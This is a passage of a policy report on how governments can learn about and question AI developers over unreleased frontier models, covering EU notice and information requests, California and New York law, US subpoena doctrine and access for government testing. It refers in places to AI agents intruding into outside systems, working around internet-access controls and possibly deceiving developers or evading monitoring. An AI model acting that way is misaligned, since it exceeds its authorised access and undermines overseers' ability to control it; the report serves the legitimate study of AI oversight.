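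Better training methods also let developers get the same capability from less computation over time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually move to a definition based on capability. It would cover a developer only if it had begun training a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both keeps the list of covered developers short, but it leaves out a company that spends heavily on distilled or split models. If meeting either test were enough, the rule would cover that company, along with some that train many harmless models.

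### The European Union's two-week notice

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of it becoming known that it will, whichever is earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the period can start before the model meets the condition because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation up front.

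Company A knew from its training plan that Model X would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so its two-week notice period should begin before training does. No other current law requires notice this early. If the period instead began when the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, around day −37, notice would be due by day −23.

The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider can also argue in the notice that the model, unusually, does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and that a provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months if there is new evidence.

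The EU AI Act's notification duty is weak because it may not cover some unreleased models. Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Recital 97 also suggests that the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

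Early notice makes sense because Company A plans to sell Model X, and in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission expects providers to estimate computation before a large pretraining run. Company A's lawyers could still argue that the model is in development until day 120. If Company A never meant to sell the model, that argument would be much stronger, and the Commission would probably receive no notice.

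The Article 52 notice belongs to the AI Act's rules for *models*. Kwon and Casper think the separate rules for *systems* may cover internal use, but those rules do not obviously require notice of an unreleased model. The Commission's power to designate models does not ensure notice either, because the Commission must first become aware of a model, and the model must fall under the Act's definition.

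Under Article 52, the Commission would probably not have learned about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, however much computation the model's training took.

### California and New York

SB 53 relies much more on publication. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, contrasts SB 53's public transparency reports with the EU's disclosures directly to regulators. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and deployment means making the model available to a third party. The public report on Model X would therefore be due on day 120, and a model kept inside the company would not need one.

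Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Company A therefore has duties under SB 53 from the first day of training, but none of them requires it to tell the state that training has begun.

In California, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Earlier drafts of the law would have made the assessments themselves public. Under the enacted version, the summaries are confidential, and OES must limit access to staff who need to see them.

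The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports in writing. If Company A chose a six-month schedule and nobody objected, Model X could go from first use to launch between two summaries. The statute also does not require a summary to list the models it covers, so a careful summary of Company A's internal risks might describe Model X in detail or never name it.

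SB 53 does reach models that nobody releases, since its definition of a frontier model depends on computation alone. The developer's published framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to internal models as well. But the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury;
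- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California's 15-day deadline would probably not have applied to the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, because it injured nobody and did little damage, and public accounts do not suggest that it deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face case is more arguable because the agents worked around controls on internet access, but the deadline would have applied only if they did so by deceiving their developer.

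*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. The report is favourable overall and calls the law a critical first step, but it finds that much of the system for checking still has to be built. California has yet to settle basic questions such as which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It also needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the outside bodies that could evaluate models. One of the report's authors now works at OES and another at Anthropic.

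California will publish its first yearly report on incidents, in anonymized form, in January 2027 at the earliest, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Until then, outsiders will have no official count of what companies have reported. In a separate yearly review, the Department of Technology will consider whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. California could use that review to address distillation each year.

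New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run its register of developers. Company A is too large to overlook, so registering it adds little beyond a contact and an official file. New York depends on the same periodic summaries as California to learn of Model X itself, and only for models with a link to the state.

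### The federal rule that never took effect

The broadest American attempt at notification came earlier, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

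The order also required anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster to report it, whether or not they had trained a model. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. Company A's 100,000 accelerators reach exactly that figure, so if they were all in one data centre, the company would have had to report them before it trained anything.

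In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finished the rule.

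These requirements did not depend on release. Company A could have been required to mention Model X up to six months before training began, and again in every later quarter. No federal requirement has replaced them, since compliance with the June 2026 order is voluntary.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

Those laws and proposals base notification on the amount of computation or on harm that has already occurred. But to decide whether a company has automated AI research, a determining body needs to know how much of that research the company's models already do.

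In late October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed making major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to build new models. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) describes the proposal's aim as giving federal officials a better view of a cycle that may be speeding up. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a task force under Jay Clayton was then shaping the government's relationship with developers. ARI's August blueprint had already worked out how such a duty might work in practice.

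The blueprint borrows from American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and to promptly report important events. Covered developers would report each quarter how far they had automated AI research and development. If the level of automation changed materially between quarterly reports, they would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it.

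ARI wants the figures to be based on things an auditor can check, above all the share of computation used for autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research. The company's own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours its models replace, would only supplement these. Each filing would also report on human review, including what fraction of the models' output a person examines. For this oversight to be meaningful, reviewers would need the power to stop a result before it enters the company's other work, enough information to judge it, and a manageable volume of output.

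For Company A, the quarterly filing might show that Model X controlled 30% of the computation for experiments and that staff checked one result in twenty. If Model X's share of computation then doubled in a month, the regulator would probably hear within days. This is uncertain because the blueprint sets no numerical threshold for a material change and leaves measurement rules to later rulemaking. Filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. The duty covers internal models, where this kind of work happens.

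This duty comes closer than the others here to a test for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. It would still fall short, as a recent investigation at Anthropic illustrates. METR, the evaluator with staff inside the company, spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training data and interviews. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

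Some of the best evidence of acceleration came from three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that without those models, the record could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

A quarterly filing on ARI's model would have shown the government how much research AI was doing at Anthropic, but not METR's estimate of how much faster the results were coming. To make that estimate, METR had to compare every model the company had built and judge what caused the speedup. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that sceptics point to Anthropic's heavy redactions and to spending on computing power that has grown even faster than capabilities. METR had considered extra computing power and rejected it as the explanation,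 but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of the report. A regulator with the filings, the test scores and the unredacted report could at least argue about the same facts.

A few days before METR published, Anthropic disclosed in papers for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Securities law required the company to consider what shareholders needed to know, but no AI statute required it to send the same warning to an agency responsible for safety.

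Disclosure has support beyond ARI. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress legislate transparency about how companies manage these risks, and that companies themselves publish more about the trend. OpenAI's own blueprint for federal law reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and concedes that effective governance requires visibility. Supporters of disclosure can still disagree about who should see the figures. The confidential filings ARI proposes make companies more likely to be candid, but they leave outside researchers, who might spot a wrong figure, with only an annual summary.

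### False alarms and paperwork

Early notice produces reports about models that turn out to be ordinary. In four months, Company A's fleet could complete 36 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP but only three of 10²⁶. If each chip costs $2 an hour to run, a 10²⁵ run costs about $16 million, which a company with $50 billion in revenue might spend on an experiment. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator could receive many notices about models that pose no concern outside the company.

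The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of "frontier" puts unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. How much that matters depends on what follows the notice. If a notice only adds a line to a confidential register, filing 36 of them in four months would take one Company A employee a few days, since the company must plan and log its training runs anyway. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If crossing the compute line triggered that wait, each false alarm could delay that use by months.

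The threshold for notifying the regulator can be low if more burdensome duties have a higher threshold that depends on more than computation. The EU follows this only in part. It requires notice at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model that reaches that number is also presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider rebuts the presumption. A company that expects notice to bring extra duties has a reason to keep a training run just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

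The burden on the regulator is harder to reduce. Somebody has to read the notices and recognise the one that matters, and OpenAI's own specialists let a test continue in June despite having the evidence. Plans also go out of date quickly. A six-month forecast like the one in the 2024 federal proposal would have listed runs that Company A later cancelled and missed others that it had not yet thought of. A small agency would probably learn more from a short notice for each run, with updates when training ends, when internal use begins and when the company retires the model, than from a long quarterly form.

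Even an honest developer will get some of this wrong, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it overlooked in July. ARI's blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements and protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith. That protection matters most for unreleased models, because for some time the developer may be the only one able to spot the mistake.

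## Information requests, subpoenas and testimony

Once a regulator knows that an unreleased model exists, it can ask the developer about it. An information request is a formal written demand for documents or answers. An administrative subpoena is an agency's own order to produce documents or give testimony. If a company refuses to comply, an American agency has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena, whereas the European Commission can fine the company without going to court.

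Both kinds of demand give the regulator only what the company already knows. If Company A never tested whether Model X can design a chip, a subpoena will not reveal whether it can.

### From the statute to contempt

In the United States, a contested demand goes through these steps:

1. Congress gives an agency the power to compel information for some purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, also requires its commissioners to approve the investigation in a resolution before staff can send a compulsory demand.
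2. Staff draft the demand. It defines its terms, describes the records and sets a date for producing them.
3. The agency serves the demand on the company, whose lawyers tell staff to stop deleting anything relevant.
4. The lawyers negotiate and, if that fails, object. At the FTC, a company has 20 days after service, or until the production date if that comes sooner, to ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. Many disputes end with a narrower demand.
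5. If the company still refuses, the agency petitions a federal district court, usually with a sworn statement from an investigator about the purpose of the inquiry. The judge orders the company to explain why it should not comply, and normally decides on the papers without a trial.
6. If the company disobeys the judge, it is in contempt of court. The judge can impose daily fines, and can jail an individual until he or she complies.

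Contempt fines may need to grow to put pressure on a large company. In 2023, Twitter missed a court's deadline for handing over data under a search warrant. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day, and Twitter owed $350,000 when it complied three days late. Company A takes in about $137 million a day, so a flat fine of $50,000 a day would cost it less than 0.04% of its revenue. If the fine doubled daily, it would exceed the company's daily revenue from the thirteenth day.

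### The tests that judges apply

In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), a federal official subpoenaed records from newspaper companies to see whether they were breaking the wage and hours law. The publishers argued that the subpoenas were unconstitutional searches and that the law did not cover their businesses. The Supreme Court held that the official did not need probable cause to believe anyone had broken the law. Instead, Congress had to have authorized the investigation for a purpose within its power, the documents had to be relevant to it, and the description of the documents had to be adequate for the inquiry without being excessive.

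The Court also held that the official could get the records before proving that the law covered the publishers, because coverage was one of the things he was investigating. This partly answers Kwon and Casper's objection that a regulator needs jurisdiction before it can demand the facts that would establish jurisdiction. An American agency with subpoena power could ask Company A how much computation went into Model X to find out whether the law applies, though it would still need to know that Company A is worth asking.

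*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) strengthened agencies' power to demand information. The FTC had required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order on pricing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and compared the agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Under this test, an agency with the necessary statutory authority could require every frontier developer to list its internal models each year without suspecting any of them of breaking the law.

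*United States v. Powell* (1964) concerned a tax summons for records that the Internal Revenue Service had already examined once. The agency could reopen those years only if there had been fraud, but the Court did not make it show grounds for suspecting fraud. It had to show four things:

- the investigation has a legitimate purpose;
- the information may be relevant to that purpose;
- the agency does not already have it;
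- the agency has followed the required procedure.

The recipient can still resist by proving abuse, for example that the agency wants to harass it or pressure it in another dispute. This defence would matter if a government used intrusive demands against a developer it disfavoured. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a media watchdog, as likely retaliation for the group's reporting. Company A could make a similar argument, but would need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

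Courts also refuse to enforce demands that would seriously disrupt a company's business, though a high cost alone is rarely enough. A company with $50 billion in revenue would struggle to show that a few hundred hours of engineers' time threatens its operations.

An appeal may not correct a trial judge's mistaken ruling on a subpoena. In *McLane v. EEOC* (2017), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sought the names and contact details of workers who had taken a strength test at a grocery distributor, after a woman failed the test on returning from maternity leave and lost her job. The trial judge refused to enforce that part of the subpoena, but the appeals court reconsidered the question from scratch and disagreed. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn such decisions only for abuse of discretion, because relevance and burden depend on the facts of the case and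 trial judges weigh them regularly. One trial judge would therefore probably decide whether the agency gets Model X's records, and whichever side lost would find the decision hard to overturn.

### The records that bear on capability

Five kinds of record are the most useful for finding out what Model X can do.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts | The best score Company A got, and how hard it tried | A careless test produces a low score |
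| Training logs | Dates, computation, checkpoints, sudden improvements | They reveal little about how the finished model performs with tools |
| Agent transcripts | What the model did at each step of a long task, and when a person intervened | The model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions |
| Internal usage data | Who uses the model, with which permissions, and how much work it does | Heavy use may follow an order from management |
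| Staff messages | What engineers believed and worried about at the time | They include jokes, guesses and boasting |

None of these sources settles the matter alone, and the agency learns most where they disagree. Suppose Company A's evaluation report puts Model X well below the level of a competent researcher, while the access logs show that staff let it run experiments overnight without checking them. The agency would then know to ask whether the tests were weak or the staff were reckless.

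In the Hugging Face case, the most useful records of OpenAI's knowledge would have been the May notes about forbidden internet access and the messages around the 27 June alert. OpenAI later described both in a public report, but a regulator with the originals could have seen what responders thought the alert meant and who overruled or ignored whom.

Agent transcripts are too long for people to read in full. If 5,000 copies of Model X each write 50 tokens per second for 120 days, they produce about 2.6 trillion tokens. A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 16 million working days to read them. The agency therefore has to search the transcripts with software or sample them, and it should draw the sample itself. If the model tries to get around a control in one transcript out of every thousand, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of containing at least one attempt,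 but that figure doesn't hold if Company A chooses the sample.

### Asking for a model whose name nobody outside knows

A demand for "all documents about Model X" is useless if the agency has never heard the name. A demand for "all documents about advanced AI" would probably fail the *Morton Salt* test as too indefinite. Instead, the agency can define the model by its features. It could ask for a list of every trained network, checkpoint or version, under any name and whether or not anyone outside can use it, that meets at least one of these conditions:

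- its training, together with that of any model it was built from or learned from, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- people outside the training and testing teams used it for their work in the past 90 days;
- it had permission to change the company's code or start jobs on its chips;
- it beat the company's best public model on any test that the company gave to both.

The first condition covers distilled models by also counting the teacher model's training. The list should give each model's code names, dates and responsible staff, so that the agency can ask for documents by name in a second demand. It should also include retired models, and the company should have to update its answer until the investigation ends.

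The agency can check the list against the company's chip use. Company A's 100,000 accelerators provide 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. The agency can ask how many hours each job used and require the hours to match the total. Model X's 40-day training run used 96 million accelerator-hours, so leaving it out would create a very large gap. This method is much worse at finding a small student model, or a forgotten checkpoint with little traffic like the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

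Agencies often use search terms to request staff messages. In May 2020, the European Commission demanded internal Facebook documents containing listed phrases. Facebook complained that terms as ordinary as "big question" would capture large amounts of irrelevant material, but the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in May 2023. Search terms will find documents about a model only if they match the words engineers used, and engineers change code names often, so it makes sense for an agency to get a list of code names first.

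### Testimony and legal privilege

Interviews help when the records are incomplete or hard to understand. An engineer can explain what a test was meant to measure, which result team members doubted, and whether an important discussion took place on a system the agency never searched. A US agency with the right statutory power can require someone to testify under oath, with a transcript and usually with a lawyer present. The FTC can also require a company to choose a representative to testify about what the company knows.

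Executives are easier to identify than engineers but often know less about the model, so an agency would do better to question them last. It could first get the list of models, then the logs and messages, and then question the staff who ran the tests and approved the permissions. By then it could show a witness a particular transcript and ask why nobody stopped the run.

Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they don't have to volunteer information. Employees may also worry about their jobs, particularly if the company's lawyer is present. Individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but corporations have no such right under American law and must hand over incriminating records.

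Legal privilege gives companies stronger protection, covering confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities issued a summons for the replies. The Supreme Court protected the replies but not the facts in them, so the government could still ask the managers the same questions.

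Company A could try to use attorney-client privilege to withhold its assessment of Model X by having a lawyer commission it. In a dispute between the FTC and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that privilege covers a communication if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if it also served a business purpose. A judge might therefore protect a memo to Company A's lawyers on whether Model X crosses a legal threshold. Regulators could probably still get the raw test scores and transcripts, since the company would need them to develop the model anyway. When they seek evidence of capabilities, they should prioritize these records over the company's written conclusions.

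Legal privilege is narrower in the EU than in the US. In competition investigations, the EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers but not with lawyers it employs, as they confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). The courts have yet to decide whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. If it does, the Commission might be able to obtain a message from Company A's engineers to its legal department that US regulators could not. EU competition law also stops the Commission from making a company admit an infringement, though the company has to answer factual questions. It is therefore better for the Commission to ask how many agents reached the internet without permission than whether the company failed to manage systemic risk.

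### Article 91 and the requests of August 2026

The EU has already used a power of this kind on AI developers. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make a request.

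Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers can submit the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office relied on discussions with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to demand information without first opening a formal case.

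The first requests went out on Monday 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. A briefing published by Mondaq, a legal news service, gives 29 August, but that can't be right because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

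The requests covered two subjects:

- Safety and security. The Commission asked how companies protect models from theft by people or by other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.
- Copyright and transparency. It asked companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data to provide them and to explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

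Mondaq's briefing says that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Boursorama and Borak give the same figure for all the requests, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. The Commission at first declined to name any recipient, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq's briefing describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for certain AI *systems*, but Article 91, which covers *models*, has no voluntary category. The briefing puts the maximum fine for ignoring an Article 91 request at €15 million or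 3% of worldwide turnover. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August. A provider that treated "simple" as "optional" would therefore take a considerable risk, although no court has ruled on the label.

As of 9 November, the AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies and had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which happened in Europe. The Commission also asked the two companies how they had changed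 their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some October reports, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, presented the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as a new investigation into the intrusions. But the subjects that article lists (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) are the ones from August. According to Virkkunen, the specific questions about incidents came in November.

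Virkkunen also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, so even an honest answer may be incomplete. Uuk reports that a group of European civil society organizations has asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute use and test results. The group also wants the Commission to be ready to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

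The AI Office has few people to check the documents companies submit. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's headline figure. Thirty companies can produce documents much faster than those 40 people can check them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the Swiss group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

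More basically, Article 91 may not apply to Model X while it is still being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models at that stage. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico conceded that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. On the official's reading, the Commission could question Company A about Model X after it had attacked someone, but perhaps not during four uneventful months of internal use.

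The Commission could still argue that it needs some facts about Model X to check whether Company A should have given notice under Article 52. It could also ask about security practices that protect all of Company A's models. If Company A answered only for its released models, a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

Article 91 also gives the Commission no power to take testimony. The AI Office can interview people during inspections under Article 75a, but according to Mondaq's briefing, that power concerns AI systems within the Office's exclusive competence. It is unclear whether an interview about such a system could cover the unreleased model behind its next version. To examine a model directly, the Commission would have to use its separate testing power under Article 92.

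### What American authorities can use now

No US federal law gives an agency the job of deciding whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, but the government could still use several older powers to obtain information about Model X.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence, grants the broadest power to demand information. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and to take sworn testimony. Biden's 2023 executive order relied mainly on this section to require reports on large training runs, according to the legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

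Before that order, the government had mostly used section 705 to survey industries. The Commerce Department last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The memorandum finds the published arguments against Biden's use of the Act weak, but notes that continuous reporting was unusual, because earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. A one-time questionnaire about internal models would be closer to past practice and therefore easier to defend.

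Section 705 appears to be subject to the Act's general expiry date, which was 30 September 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them.

The administration nevertheless used the Act in October to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. That spending power would have expired on the same day as section 705. On 16 November, the government announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America lists under the Act.

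Congress therefore very probably extended the Act, and section 705 appears to be in force in early December 2026. The extension may be short. The temporary law that funds the government ends on 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and section 705 could lapse that day if the same law extended the Act. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would extend the Act by five years. A determining body that relied on section 705 would depend on Congress continuing to renew it.

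The FTC has a more permanent power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file special reports on their business and practices even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments in AI companies and gave them 45 days to respond. Its staff published a report a year later. For suspected deception or unfair practices, the FTC can also issue civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that covers documents, written answers and testimony. In 2023, it used one to ask OpenAI, among many other things, how the company dealt with false statements its models made about people.

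On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency is asking about unreleased models.

The FTC could probably find a reason to request records about Model X. If Company A had told customers that it kept its agents under control, records of Model X escaping a test would help show whether the claim was deceptive. But the FTC would be deciding whether Company A misled people, so it could collect excellent evidence that Model X can automate AI research and still have no legal reason to make a finding about that capability.

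Congress has the widest discretion over what to ask. Its committees can demand documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could legislate, including the automation of AI research. They don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, though they often respect it. If a company refuses, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena under a dedicated statute, while the House usually has to vote to sue. Either chamber can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department may decline.

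Congressional demands on AI companies will probably increase. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI, so several committees may ask Company A overlapping questions. A committee could publish what it learned about Model X, but it could not make a legal finding unless Congress gave it that role. Its staff would also need considerable technical help to interpret training logs.

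### Enforcement against a four-month clock

If Company A cooperates, four months may be long enough. Suppose the agency learns of Model X on day 0, takes ten days to draft a demand and allows 45 days for the answer, as the FTC did in 2024. The answer arrives on day 55, leaving 65 days before the launch to read it and ask follow-up questions. The European requests were slower, with 74 days between the first requests and the specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. At that pace, if the first demand for Model X went out on day 10, the second round would begin on day 84.

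The timeline is very different if Company A refuses. Suppose the agency serves its demand on day 10 and Company A objects on day 30. If the agency takes six weeks to reject the objection and two more to go to court, its petition reaches a judge on day 86. If the judge rules after two months, which would be fairly quick, the order comes on day 146. By then, Model X has been on sale for almost four weeks, and Company A hasn't yet appealed.

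Real disputes have lasted much longer.

| Dispute | What the government wanted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee and Backpage, a classified-ads site | Internal records on how the site screened ads for sex trafficking | Subpoena in October 2015; the Supreme Court refused to pause enforcement in September 2016: about 11 months |
| EEOC and McLane | Names and contact details of workers who took a test | Trial judge refused in November 2012; the appeals court ruled for the EEOC again in May 2017: four and a half years |
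| FTC and Boehringer Ingelheim | Internal analyses of a patent settlement, some of them withheld as privileged | Subpoena in 2009; final appeal ruling on privilege in June 2018: more than eight years |

These cases are unusual, since most recipients agree to a narrower demand within weeks or months. The Backpage case is the most relevant to Model X because the Senate won at every important stage, yet the case still lasted almost three times as long as the period in which Model X was used internally. If Company A resisted for that long, it would have launched Model X and perhaps trained its successor before the agency saw any documents.

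Courts can shorten the wait by ordering production while an appeal continues. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an appeal can go ahead after the government has received the material, because a court can still order the government to return or destroy the copies. A statute on AI could make production during appeal the normal rule and set short deadlines for objections. It could also require companies to produce an agreed core of records within days, such as the list of internal models and their test results. The parties could then litigate over staff messages without delaying everything else.

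Without such deadlines, Company A has most of the leverage in the negotiation. If the agency needs an answer before day 120, both sides know that it will probably miss that date by going to court. The agency may well accept a shorter list of documents to get them on time, and it will have to choose what to give up before it has seen any of them.

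## Government testing of an unreleased model

A determining body that tests Model X itself can learn things Company A doesn't know. For example, it can ask the model to design a chip even if nobody at the company has tried that. How much the tester can conclude depends on which version it gets, how much of that version it can access, how hard it works to bring out the model's abilities, and how many attempts it has time for.

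### From black-box use to the weights

In early 2024, outside testers of the leading commercial models could usually send prompts, read the replies and do little else. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared this to judging software without reading or changing its source code. They distinguished four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and study the outputs.
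- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model: its weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

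An agency can demand most of the outside-the-box material in writing, but it needs access to the model for everything else. The table shows what a tester could conclude about Model X at each level of access, from the shallowest at the top to the deepest at the bottom.

| Access to Model X | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box use of the launch version | Set tasks, count successes, try jailbreaks | Model X can do whatever it did in the test; a failure may only be a refusal |
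| Safeguards off | Repeat the tasks with a helpful-only version and no filters | What Company A's staff could get from it |
| Reasoning traces and token probabilities | Read the steps, see how close the model came | Whether it lacked the ability, gave up or cheated |
| Fine-tuning | Train it on solved examples, then test again | Whether a little practice brings out an ability that prompts missed |
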